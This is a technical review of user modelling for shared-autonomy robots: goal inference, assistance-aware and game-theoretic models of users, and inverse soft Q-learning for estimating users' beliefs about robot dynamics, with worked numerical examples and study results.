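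Jain fitted β with assistance off, then used it with assistance both off and on. Jain compared people's own values of β with other people's, but did not report the results separately for assisted trials. Participants finished faster when assistance was based on both their commands and the hand's distance from each goal than when it was based on distance alone, and the difference was significant for those without impairments. This supports using the commands, but it does not show that a β fitted without assistance was right for assisted driving. The distance term also counts the robot's own motion as evidence, an error that Javdani and colleagues had avoided.

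Fitting β with assistance on would not solve the problem by itself. In the earlier example with objects A and B and three possible commands, let β = 1 describe unassisted steering. If the robot is moving toward the wrong object half the time, the β with the lowest log-loss for single commands falls to 0.51. It falls because the fixed model treats resting and braking as mistakes, not because the person's hand has become less steady. If the robot is always moving toward the right object, the best nonnegative β is zero, and the robot would learn to ignore the commands.

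*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates a different kind of rationality while the robot is helping. In its level-k model, people differ in how many steps they reason about what their partner will do. The system computes a policy for each level in advance. It then estimates the probability of each level by comparing the person's movements with each policy's predictions, and uses all these probabilities to choose its next action. This allows for people who anticipate the robot to different degrees, but a tremor or a faulty joystick also changes the observed movements. If the candidate policies differ only in level, the system can only interpret such a change as a different depth of reasoning.

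## User models that take the robot's help into account

An assistance-aware user model makes the probability of a command depend on what the robot is doing or is expected to do. Designers have made different assumptions about how much the person knows about the robot's actions.

| What the command depends on | What the user has to know |
|---|---|
| State, goal and the robot's present assistance | How the robot is moving now |
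| State and a goal that can change to the robot's | Which goal the robot seems to be heading for |
| State, goal and the robot's control law | How strongly the robot will correct errors from now on |
| State, goal and the robot's goal belief | How the robot interprets commands |

### Reacting to the robot's present movement

The simplest version is p(u|x,a,g), which keeps the Boltzmann form but computes the cost of each command using T(x′|x,u,a). The modeled person therefore accounts for the robot's current action a when choosing a command u.

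For example, let object A be to the left of the robot hand and B to the right. The hand moves at speed u + a, where positive numbers point right. The person wants it to move toward their goal at speed 1, so the desired speed d is 1 for someone who wants B and −1 for someone who wants A. The cost of a command is

(u + a − d)² + ru²,

where r sets how much the person minds pushing. If the probability of a command falls exponentially with β times this cost, each command adds

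4β[u + a/(1 + r)]

to the log-odds of B against A. A fixed user model would add only 4βu.

The difference matters most when people brake. Let β = 0.5 and r = 0, and let the robot move toward B at speed 2. A person who wants B pushes back with u = −1 to slow the hand to the speed they want. This push favors B by 7.4 to 1 under the new model, but favors A by the same ratio under the fixed model.

Under the new model, doing nothing also counts as evidence. If the robot moves toward B at speed 1 and the person gives no input, the log-odds of B rise by 2 per step. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the robot mistook its own drift for evidence. Here the inference can be valid, because someone who wanted A, was watching, and could push without effort would probably have pushed left. But the strength of the inference depends on r. At r = 3, no input adds only 0.5 per step. A robot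 that sets r too low for someone who finds the joystick tiring will therefore mistake a lack of strength for agreement.

The model should also account for the user's reaction time. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see, so a robot that updates fifty times a second should compare each command with its movement about ten updates earlier. Even quick reactions may depend on more than the current movement. In *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, Sullivan and colleagues had pairs of people reach together and varied how accurate each person had to be. People's fast, involuntary corrections after a sudden visual disturbance depended on their partner's task as well as their own. The partners were human, but the result suggests that a model based only on current motion may leave out what a practised user expects.

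### Adopting the robot's goal

The robot's movement can also change what the person is trying to do. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that knows of a better goal than the one the person chose, for example because the bottle they chose is too heavy. In the model, the person infers the robot's goal from its latest movements. They then adopt that goal with probability ρ, called their adaptability, and otherwise keep their own.

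The robot knows neither ρ nor the person's current goal, so it keeps a joint probability distribution over both. If the person keeps pushing left while the robot goes right, low values of ρ become more probable and the robot eventually goes left. If the person starts pushing right, high values become more probable and the robot keeps going right.

In one study, 51 people chose which of two bottles to clear from a table first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal. Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot, 12 went for the other bottle in at least one of three trials, compared with 2 of the 17 whose robot followed their preference. Trust did not differ significantly between these two groups, but people trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for its own goal (p = 0.010).

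Once someone has switched, their commands are weak evidence of what they originally wanted. If ρ is 0.75 and the robot is clearly heading right, only 6 per cent of the people who started out wanting the left bottle still want it after two steps. If people push right 80 per cent of the time when they currently want the right bottle and 10 per cent when they want the left, a push to the right would normally favour the right bottle by 8 to 1, but as evidence of the original preference it now does so by only 1.06 to 1. The model also can't distinguish a person whom the robot has convinced from one who has given up, because both push right.

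This model still contains a fixed user model, in which the person's command depends only on their current goal and the state. The commands in the study were left, right and forward, so the model could not represent someone who rests while the robot works.

### Two controllers that expect each other

A person who has used a robot for a while may respond to what they expect it to do next. Differential games model this situation as two or more players continuously acting on the same moving system, each trying to minimise their own cost. A Nash equilibrium is a set of control laws, one for each player, such that no player could lower their cost by changing only their own law.

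The scalar example of a person and a robot holding a hand over a mark becomes a game if the robot has costs too. The person minimises the total of q_h x² + u² and the robot minimises the total of q_r x² + a². At equilibrium, both push in proportion to the error, u = −px and a = −lx, and the gains satisfy

p² + 2lp = q_h and l² + 2pl = q_r.

The equations are coupled because each contains the other player's gain. The more one side corrects, the less the other needs to. If both weights are 3, both gains are 1, whereas either player alone would use 1.73. For an arm with several joints, x is a vector and the laws are

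u = −R_h⁻¹Bᵀ P_h x and a = −R_r⁻¹Bᵀ P_r x.

The matrix B describes how pushes move the arm, and each R sets the penalty on one player's effort. Each P describes the future penalty a player expects from a given error. The Riccati equation for each P also contains the other player's P.

To solve these equations, the robot needs to know something about the person. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) had the robot estimate the person's control law during the movement and react to it at the same time. They combined the game with an observer, an algorithm that estimates an unmeasured quantity from its effects. Drnach and Ting explain in *Ask this robot for a helping hand* that the person held a handle on the robot and moved it to a preset target. The robot used the difference between the expected and actual motion to estimate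 how the person responded to errors.

Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, extend this observer to following a moving target and give its equations. In the scalar example, the robot predicts the position x̂ from its own push and its current estimate p̂ of the person's gain:

dx̂/dt = −p̂x + a − Γ(x̂ − x).

It then corrects the estimate:

dp̂/dt = η(x̂ − x)x.

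The constant Γ keeps the prediction close to the real position, and η sets how fast the robot learns. If the person is weaker than the robot thinks, the hand returns to the mark more slowly than predicted, and p̂ falls. The robot then recalculates its own gain as

l = −p̂ + √(p̂² + q_r),

which rises as p̂ falls. A weaker person therefore gets more help. The estimate is sure to reach the person's true gain only if the movement varies enough.

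Li and colleagues report that the interaction was stable and that the observer identified the control laws precisely. Drnach and Ting report that, in simulations, the robot kept up with a person whose strategy changed slowly, as in recovery from an injury, and with one whose strategy varied a lot. In experiments with healthy people, the robot helped more when the user was too weak to finish the reach. As the user improved, it gradually began to work against them to challenge them.

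In Musić and Hirche's simulation, the observer recovered a simulated person's gains of 10 for position and 5 for velocity while the robot was helping. Musić and Hirche set the learning constant to 10,000 in the simulation but lowered it to 10 for shared control with a person, because the observer was sensitive to measurement noise. The operator tracked the target better with the robot than alone, and the robot's gains settled to constant values.

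Musić and Hirche take the settled gains as a sign that the partners found an equilibrium, although they say it is unknown whether people follow such a control law. The settled gains are weak evidence, because the robot's gain would also settle if the person ignored the robot and always used the same gain. In the scalar example, any positive gain p is a best response to the robot when q_h = p² + 2lp, so behaviour at one level of assistance can't contradict the theory. Musić and Hirche also point out that earlier studies of reaching don't support the cost function that Li and colleagues assumed for the person.

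A stronger test is to change the robot's control law and see whether people change theirs. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, did this with 30 people wearing a motorised wrist exoskeleton. As a setting λ increases from 0 to 1, the robot's controller gives less weight to the robot's effort and more to the person's. The game model predicts that people will then leave more of the work to the robot. In the scalar example, if the robot's controller weights both efforts equally, the robot's gain rises from 1 to 1.25 and the person's falls from 1 to 0.89.

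The controller looks a limited time ahead, as people do when planning movements. It repeatedly searches for the human costs whose equilibrium best fits the recent recordings. Hafs and colleagues found that the interaction stayed stable and took less human effort. They also found that individuals had consistent styles and that changing λ changed people's behaviour. They conclude that people understand a partner's control strategy and adapt to it in line with game theory. The lower effort alone would not show this, because a stronger robot leaves smaller errors to correct even if the person's gain stays the same.

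*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* describes the design problem as a chicken-and-egg dilemma, in which the robot's costs should suit the person's, but the person's costs change with the robot's. Its solution is a loop with three steps:

1. Estimate both players' gains from recent measurements, giving less weight to older ones.
2. Find costs for which these gains come as close as possible to satisfying the coupled Riccati equations.
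3. Choose new costs for the robot so that the equilibrium with this person best serves an overall objective set by the designer.

In one simulation of a road-maintenance vehicle with a robot arm, the operator suddenly places a hundred times less weight on one of the errors halfway through, and their best gain for it falls from 3.16 to 0.72. A fixed controller designed for the original operator would rely on effort that the operator no longer makes.

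These controllers estimate how a person corrects errors, but they don't have to infer the person's goal. Li and colleagues set the target in advance, and Hafs and colleagues assume the robot knows the desired path. A robot that has to infer the goal can't compute the equilibrium for the true goal, and the person may know that the robot is unsure. The person's commands may then depend on the robot's belief about the goal as well as its control law.

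### Commands meant to inform the robot

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, accounts for how the person's input depends on the robot's help. It is a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The person's best command may be one that helps the robot infer the reward, even if it moves the arm less efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the person's best strategy in such a game is not always to act as they would alone.

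In shared autonomy, the user model becomes p(u|x,b,g), where b is the robot's belief about the user's goal. This assumes the person knows roughly what the robot believes and how a command will change that belief. The assumption is demanding if the robot doesn't display its belief, although people can learn some of this by trial and error.

Whether a robot should expect such commands depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose there are three cups ahead, one slightly to the left, one in the middle and one slightly to the right. A literal user pushes in whatever direction moves the hand efficiently, while a teaching user exaggerates the direction to make the goal clear. The invented probabilities are:

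| User and goal | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, left cup | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Literal, middle cup | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Literal, right cup | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Teaching, left cup | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Teaching, middle cup | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Teaching, right cup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A literal user who wants the right cup usually starts by pushing forward. A robot that expects teaching then gives the middle cup a probability of 90 per cent, because a user who was teaching it to choose the right cup would have pushed right. A second forward push raises this to 99 per cent. A robot that expects a literal user gives the middle cup only 41 per cent after the first push and can wait for more evidence.

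The opposite mistake does little harm. A teaching user who wants the right-hand cup usually pushes right, and a robot that expects a literal user then gives that cup a 75 per cent probability. The robot could have been 90 per cent sure, but it still favours the correct cup.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this asymmetry holds in general when both sides want the same outcome. A robot that expects a literal person does at least as well, with either kind of person, as a robot that wrongly expects a literal person to teach. The first robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with the second can't improve the result. A teaching person chooses the commands that work best with the first robot, so they do at least as well together as a literal person and that robot would.

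This is a reason not to assume, without evidence, that users are teaching the robot, but it doesn't justify the fixed user model. Someone who brakes because the hand is moving too fast isn't trying to teach the robot, but they aren't steering as they would alone either.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A richer user model has more unknowns, and the recordings may not determine them. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, start from a pair of control laws and look for every pair of cost functions under which those laws form a Nash equilibrium. Their example is a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second, whose driver and automatic system share the steering wheel. Each one's cost function penalises distance from the lane's centre, pointing in the wrong direction, steering angle and effort.

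The algorithm found a cost function that reproduced the observed behaviour exactly but differed from the true one. Relative to the weight on the driver's own effort, the recovered weight on lane position was 0.32 instead of the true 0.5, and the weight on direction was 0.83 instead of 0.25. An engineer using the recovered weights would conclude that the driver cares mainly about direction, although the true weight on lane position is twice that on direction. The recovered weight on the steering angle was negative, as if the driver liked turning the wheel.

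Kumar and Reddy obtained these weights after ruling out costs that combine different errors. Without that restriction, the algorithm found another set of costs with two equilibria, one that matched the observed behaviour and one that the driver and the system had never shown.

More recordings would not have helped, because the behaviour in the example was already free of noise. Part of the ambiguity arises because the sum of the two torques immediately determines the steering angle, so the angle provides no separate information. When Kumar and Reddy ignored this and modelled the angle as changing gradually, none of the equilibria they obtained matched the observed behaviour.

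The ambiguity matters little while the robot keeps the same control law, because all the cost functions that fit predict the same commands. But if the robot uses one of them to design a new control law, the person may not respond as predicted. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over a player's possible costs instead of choosing one set. In a simulated shared-control example, this produces a range of predictions that the robot can use to plan cautiously. The distribution prevents false certainty, but identifying the right costs requires observing different behaviour, for example under a different level of assistance.

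### Where the mutual modelling stops

When the user and the robot each anticipate the other, the model becomes circular, a problem the fixed user model avoids. A Nash equilibrium removes this circularity by assuming that both have already settled on mutually consistent expectations, but a new user has had no chance to do so.

The answer is also hard to compute. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes assistance as a stochastic game in which neither player sees everything. Such games are intractable in general because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially. The paper treats hindsight optimization, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the adaptability model as simplified versions that a computer can handle. Each restricts the problem, for example by assuming that the robot already knows how the person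 acts for each goal.

Some games are equivalent to a simpler problem with a single planner. In the scalar example, a planner that controlled both pushes and minimised 2x² + u² + a² would choose the same gains of 1 as two players who each have a weight of 3. Because an exact match exists only in special cases, Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, approximate a given game with a single-planner problem. They used this method to design a controller for a large vehicle with a robot arm and tested it with sixteen people. The controller still needs a model of the operator's costs, so the simplification reduces the computation but not the uncertainty about the person.

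Another solution is to stop the reasoning after a few steps. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, the lowest-level user ignores the robot, as in the fixed user model. The robot's first policy is the best response to that user. The next user responds to that policy, and so on. With both weights at 3, the scalar example gives:

| Step | Who responds | Gain |
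|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person ignoring the robot | 1.73 |
| 1 | Robot | 0.72 |
| 2 | Person | 1.16 |
| 3 | Robot | 0.93 |
| 4 | Person | 1.04 |

The gains approach the equilibrium value of 1 so quickly that a few levels are enough. But the higher levels are hard to tell apart, since a gain of 1.04 may look the same as a gain of 1 in a noisy recording. A person with different costs can also look like one who reasons differently about the robot, as in the earlier scalar example.

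The robot can keep a mixture of user models instead of choosing one level. This system keeps a mixture of its levels and gives less weight to older evidence. In simulations without human participants, acting on the whole mixture performed better than responding only to the most probable level or averaging the robot policies for the different levels. In *Human Cognitive Learning in Shared Control via Differential Game*, Wu, Jiang and Wang also have the machine learn the user's level of reasoning.

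Mixtures can help with goal inference too. In the earlier four-command example, the fixed model alone favoured A by 7 to 1, but a robot that initially gave equal weight to the fixed model and the correct likelihood would end up favouring B, the right goal, by about 10 to 1. This works because the fixed model predicts the observed commands poorly and soon loses most of its weight. But a mixture contains only the kinds of user the designer thought of, and a robot may need to recognise someone who is not responding to it at all.

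### When silence looks like agreement

In the four-command example, the robot was already moving toward B, so under the correct likelihood each silent step was six times as probable if the person wanted B as if they wanted A. If the robot updates fifty times a second and treats each update as a new decision by the person, ten silent steps, which take a fifth of a second, multiply the odds of B over A by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

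The person may have let go of the joystick because their hand slipped, they were tired or someone spoke to them. After ten seconds, the robot would have counted 500 steps without input as evidence for B. If the person came back and pushed left, each push would favour A by only 2.8 to 1, as before. They would have to push continuously for about 17 seconds to restore even odds, and the robot's hand would probably have reached B long before then.

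This error differs from the fixed model's. The 6 to 1 figure may be correct for a single moment chosen at random from recordings of attentive people. But multiplying it by itself for every update is wrong, because someone who is resting now will probably still be resting a fiftieth of a second later. Applying it to someone who has stopped paying attention is also wrong.

The error can reinforce itself. As the robot becomes more confident, it may move faster toward B. In the model at the start of this section, the evidence from silence is proportional to the robot's speed, so the next silent step counts as even stronger evidence. Javdani and colleagues removed this positive feedback by scoring only the commands, but the user model brings it back if the person has let go.

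One remedy is to add a user who has let go to the mixture. This user gives no commands, whatever their goal. Let ε be the probability, before the silence starts, that the person has let go. If attentive people still act independently at each step, n silent steps favour B over A by

[(1 − ε)0.6ⁿ + ε] / [(1 − ε)0.1ⁿ + ε].

| Silent steps | No allowance for letting go | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
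| 1 | 6 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 216 to 1 | 108 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | 60 million to 1 | 7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

If the model allows even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person has let go, the odds drop from 60 million to 1 down to 7 to 1. With ε = 0.01, the evidence for B is strongest after three steps and then weakens. An attentive person would probably have given some command by then, so a long silence increasingly suggests that nobody is steering. If the goals start out equally likely, the probability that the person has let go is 77 per cent after ten steps.

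However, this mixture can underestimate the chance that a pause is deliberate. Someone who is satisfied with the robot's progress may choose to rest for several seconds, but the formula treats each moment of rest as independent of the last, which makes a long deliberate rest too improbable. A better model would include how long attentive people rest when the robot is right and how long they wait before objecting when it is wrong. To fit it, a designer would need recordings of pauses by people with known goals, including pauses that had nothing to do with the robot.

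Without such recordings, a designer can cap the evidence from silence. The robot could count an unbroken pause once, as at most 6 to 1, however long it lasts. Starting from even odds, silence could then raise the probability of B to at most 86 per cent until the person gives another command. A left push worth 2.8 to 1 for A would reduce the odds for B to about 2 to 1, and a second would make A slightly more probable than B. The cap could also depend on the user. For someone who has difficulty pushing, silence is weaker evidence of agreement, and the safest cap may be close to 1 to 1.

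## Estimating what the user believes about the robot's dynamics

The user models described so far assume that the person knows how the arm responds to the joystick, regardless of what they know about the robot's assistance. But a person's internal dynamics model, their beliefs about how the robot will move in response to a command, can also be wrong. For example, they may overlook the arm's inertia or misjudge its speed. A command that makes sense given those beliefs can look like a command for a different goal.

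### Braking too late

Suppose a robot hand slides along a rail toward two cups, A at 20 centimetres and B at 40. Pushing the joystick accelerates the hand forward at 10 centimetres per second squared, and pulling it accelerates the hand backward at the same rate. The quickest way to stop at either cup is to push for the first half of the distance and pull for the second half, which means switching at 10 centimetres for A and at 20 for B.

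The person wants A but thinks the hand moves only while they push it, so they push until it reaches A. By then the hand is moving at 20 centimetres per second. It slides past A, they pull back to return it, and it comes to rest 20 centimetres beyond A, exactly at B. For those four seconds, they have given the same commands as someone who wanted B and knew exactly how the arm moves.

A fixed user model calculates Q_g from the arm's true dynamics, so it predicts that someone who wants A will start pulling back halfway there. This user instead keeps pushing for another 0.6 seconds. At fifty updates a second that is 29 commands, and if each favours B by 1.2 to 1, together they favour it by almost 200 to 1. The pull that follows doesn't correct the estimate, because someone who wants B has to brake at that point, and so does someone who has overshot A and needs to go back.

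As with misread reactions to the robot's help, lowering β would shrink the error, but the error would still favour the further cup every time.

If the robot uses the person's beliefs instead of the true dynamics, the same commands suggest that the person wants cup A. The late pushing fits both cups, since someone who expects the hand to stop at once has no reason to brake early. The pull fits only A, since someone with these beliefs who wanted B would expect pulling to move the hand away from it.

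### Fitting beliefs to commands on known tasks

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate these beliefs from a person's commands. Their method reverses the usual inference by giving people tasks whose goals the robot knows and treating the dynamics they believe in as the unknown. Fitting a model to recorded states, commands and next states can show how the robot moves, but not how the person thinks it moves, because the recorded next state is what the robot did. Only the person's choice of command depends on what they expected it to do.

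Let R_i(x,u,x′) be the known reward for moving from x to x′ with command u in task i, and let T_φ(x′|x,u) be the internal dynamics model, with unknown parameters φ. The person follows a Boltzmann model, with β absorbed into the units of reward:

p_i(u|x) ∝ exp(Q_i(x,u)).

The soft Bellman equation ties the Q-values to the beliefs:

Q_i(x,u) = Σ_{x′} T_φ(x′|x,u) [R_i(x,u,x′) + γV_i(x′)], where V_i(x) = log Σ_u exp(Q_i(x,u)).

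A command's Q-value is the reward the person expects from it plus the discounted value of the state they expect to reach. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation is "soft" because V_i is a smoothed maximum, which allows for the person sometimes giving a command other than the best one. Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share T_φ, so changing φ changes the Q-values and the probability of every recorded command. Reddy and colleagues call their search for the best φ "inverse soft Q-learning."

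Solving the Bellman equation afresh for every candidate φ would be slow, so the method adjusts the Q-values and φ together. Let δ_i(x,u) be the left side of the Bellman equation minus the right side. The method minimizes

−Σ log p_i(u|x) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(x,u)²,

where the first sum runs over the recorded commands in all tasks and the second over all tasks, states and commands. The first term rewards Q-values that make the recorded commands probable. The second, weighted by ρ, penalizes Q-values that don't follow from any consistent set of beliefs. This is the penalty method, a standard way to turn a strict constraint into a cost. When the states are continuous, Reddy and colleagues apply the penalty only to a sample of states that random commands produce, and let T_φ predict a single next state instead of a distribution.

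Economists use similar estimators to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one that also subtracts a penalty for Bellman errors from the log-likelihood. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which corresponds to assuming that a robot's user knows how the arm moves.

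### Ruling out convenient beliefs

Several internal models usually fit the same commands. If the only task is to reach A, any push fits a model in which the person thought it would take the hand straight to A. Reddy and colleagues offer two remedies.

One way to narrow down what the user believes about the robot's dynamics is to record commands from several tasks. If a person pushes right both when asked to reach A and when asked to reach B, they cannot believe that this push leads straight to both. The more tasks there are, the fewer beliefs are consistent with all the commands.

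The other is the action intent prior, which assumes that the person expects a movement the robot can really make but may be wrong about which command produces it:

T_φ(x′|x,u) = Σ_v T(x′|x,v) f_φ(v|x,u).

Here T is the robot's real dynamics, and f_φ(v|x,u) is the probability that someone who gives command u intends the effect of command v. The prior suits a person who has mixed up two buttons, but it would exclude the mistaken belief in the rail example, because no command stops a moving hand instantly.

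Rawat and Rust point out that behaviour alone provides too few numbers to determine a person's rewards and beliefs. A similar count shows how much the two remedies help even when the rewards are known. On a grid of 49 cells with four commands, one task reveals at most 147 independent probabilities, three for each cell. An unrestricted internal model has 9,408 unknowns, 48 for each of the 196 combinations of cell and command, because each combination could lead to any of the 49 cells. Even 49 tasks, one for each target cell, supply only 7,203 probabilities. The action intent prior cuts the unknowns to 588, and four tasks supply that many probabilities. Matching the number of unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but it is necessary unless the designer adds assumptions.

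Researchers outside robotics have also used known rewards to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win. Given that goal and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer from where the players serve how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

### Executing what the user expects

Once the robot has T_φ, it can help without inferring a goal. When the person gives command u, the robot works out which next state they expect and executes the action that comes closest to producing it:

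a = the action that minimizes D[T_φ(x′|x,u) ‖ T(x′|x,a)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Reddy and colleagues call this method internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It keeps no estimate of the user's goal, so the robot's help cannot push accumulated evidence toward the wrong goal. The robot also does not need a list of possible goals.

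Suppose the person expects a full push to move the hand along the rail at a steady 5 centimetres per second. The robot accelerates to that speed and holds it. When the person lets go at A, the robot brakes as hard as it can, and the hand stops 1.25 centimetres past the cup instead of 20. The person expected it to stop immediately, but the robot prevents most of the overshoot by never letting the hand move faster than the person expects.

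The robot can also use the learned model T_φ to correct goal inference, by calculating Q_g with it instead of the true dynamics, as in the rail example.

### Simulated users and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs they had chosen. In a seven-by-seven grid, the users mixed up the four direction commands, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different cells. The method recovered the first kind of confusion more easily, and its accuracy rose with the number of training tasks. The action intent prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied.

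In a second simulation, the user steered a point toward a target with arrow keys. The keys accelerated the point, but the user believed they set its velocity. Without assistance, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method correctly learned that the user expected no velocity to carry over from one step to the next, and with transfer the point went almost straight to the target.

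A third simulation used the learned beliefs to infer what a user wanted. With these beliefs, standard inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers rewards from behaviour, succeeded where it had failed by assuming that a user who had the commands mixed up knew the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues also tested a variant of the method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). The variant estimated the rewards and beliefs together, without known tasks, and did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

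The test with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible flag positions served as a training task. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 games, then played 45 games alone and 45 with transfer, in an order that varied between people. The internal model was a weighted mixture of 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters. Game speed mattered much more than the other parameters, and the best fit was slower than the real game. This matched how people played, because they crashed as if they underestimated gravity.

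Assistance raised the success rate (F(1,11) = 109.58) and lowered the crash rate (F(1,11) = 126.33), both with p < 0.0001. With twelve people, statistics this large imply that everyone crashed less often with assistance and that at most one person failed to land successfully more often. The lander also moved 30 per cent more slowly on average. Players rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 7, including these:

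| Statement | Alone | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The difference was not significant for the first statement but was significant for the other three. Although the robot was replacing people's commands, they did not feel that it carried out fewer of them.

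The number of actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. Reddy and colleagues attribute the increase to the players, who could switch thrusters more often and so keep the lander steadier. But if the count covers the commands the lander executed, the robot may have done some of the switching.

The study shows that this assistance works, but it is weaker evidence that people held the beliefs the method inferred. A slower game is easier for anyone, including someone who understands gravity but reacts late. The method has no term for reaction time, so it may attribute late commands to a belief that the lander falls slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought. A third condition, in which the robot slowed the lander by 30 per cent without modelling anyone's beliefs, would have shown how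 much the inference contributed.

For each participant, the robot used a model of beliefs fitted to the unassisted games of earlier participants, not to their own play. This lets a new user get help at once, but the study does not show that the method can tell one person's misconceptions from another's.

### Wrong beliefs in practised users

Research on brain–computer interfaces gives more direct evidence of mistaken beliefs, because it separates them from reaction time. *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) estimated both a monkey's internal model of a cursor and the delay before the monkey could respond to what it saw. The internal model differed from the cursor's real dynamics and explained the monkey's brain signals significantly better than the real dynamics did.

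*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015) extended this work to two monkeys. Their brain activity took 100 and 133 milliseconds to respond to a new target. But during a movement, their commands pointed most accurately at the target from where the cursor was at that moment, not from where they had last seen it, so they must have been predicting its position.

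The method assumes that the monkey predicts the cursor's position with its internal model and aims straight at the target from there. It then finds the model under which the recorded brain activity best fits this assumption. On trials that Golub and colleagues held out from fitting, a mismatch between the internal model and the real interface explained about 65 per cent of the errors in the cursor's direction. When the cursor took a roundabout path, the brain activity would often have sent it straight to the target if the interface had worked as the monkey believed. The monkeys made these errors even though they were skilled with the interface and reached nearly every target, usually in less than a second.

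The mismatch also affected speed. The monkeys meant to keep the cursor more still before a movement, and to move it faster during the movement, than the interface allowed. This may help explain why monkeys using a standard decoder had so much trouble stopping on a target. Gilja and colleagues reduced that problem by relabelling the intended velocities.

The result may not carry over to a joystick, however. Golub and colleagues recorded dozens of neurons at once, and many patterns of activity produce the same cursor movement. Those patterns can reflect different intended movements, and the fit relies on these differences. When they fitted the model to the cursor's velocity alone, it no longer explained the errors. A joystick with two or three axes provides about as few numbers as the cursor's velocity. Reddy and colleagues compensate with strong assumptions, using internal models with at most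 seven parameters for continuous tasks.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

Outside the training tasks, the robot knows neither the person's goal nor whether their beliefs about the joystick are right. Suppose goal A is on the left, goal B is on the right, and the person pushes right. They may want B and understand the joystick, or want A and think the joystick works in reverse. If the situation is symmetrical, each command is as likely under one explanation as under the other, so the robot can't tell which is true however many commands it observes.

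Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair (p,R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains everything about how the person thinks, including any false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. So even knowing exactly what a person does in every situation doesn't reveal what they want.

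Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Three very simple pairs fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the least rewarding action.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these pairs are about as simple as any that fit, while a realistic account of human biases is more complex. The realistic pair also has an equally simple opposite, or nearly so, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. Choosing between such pairs requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observation can't supply.

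Inverse soft Q-learning assumes that people adopt the assigned task as their own goal, choose sensibly given their beliefs, and hold the same beliefs in later tasks. Under these assumptions, a single trial in the example, in which a researcher asks the person to reach B, would reveal whether they think the joystick is reversed. The theorem is compatible with the method, but it shows that the method depends on these assumptions. If people in the training tasks were bored or exploring, the robot would wrongly infer from their behavior that they had a false belief about the arm.

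A method that doesn't know the user's tasks can rely on other assumptions. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates rewards and beliefs together, using a prior over how accurate the person's beliefs are. The method performed robustly in simulated control tasks when the prior assumed very accurate beliefs. That assumption suits a skilled user better than someone using a robot arm for the first time.

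Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a very slightly wrong user model can lead to a very wrong reward function. They also criticize Hong and Bhatia's more reassuring linear bound because it uses a measure under which two reward functions can be very close yet rank behaviours in opposite orders.

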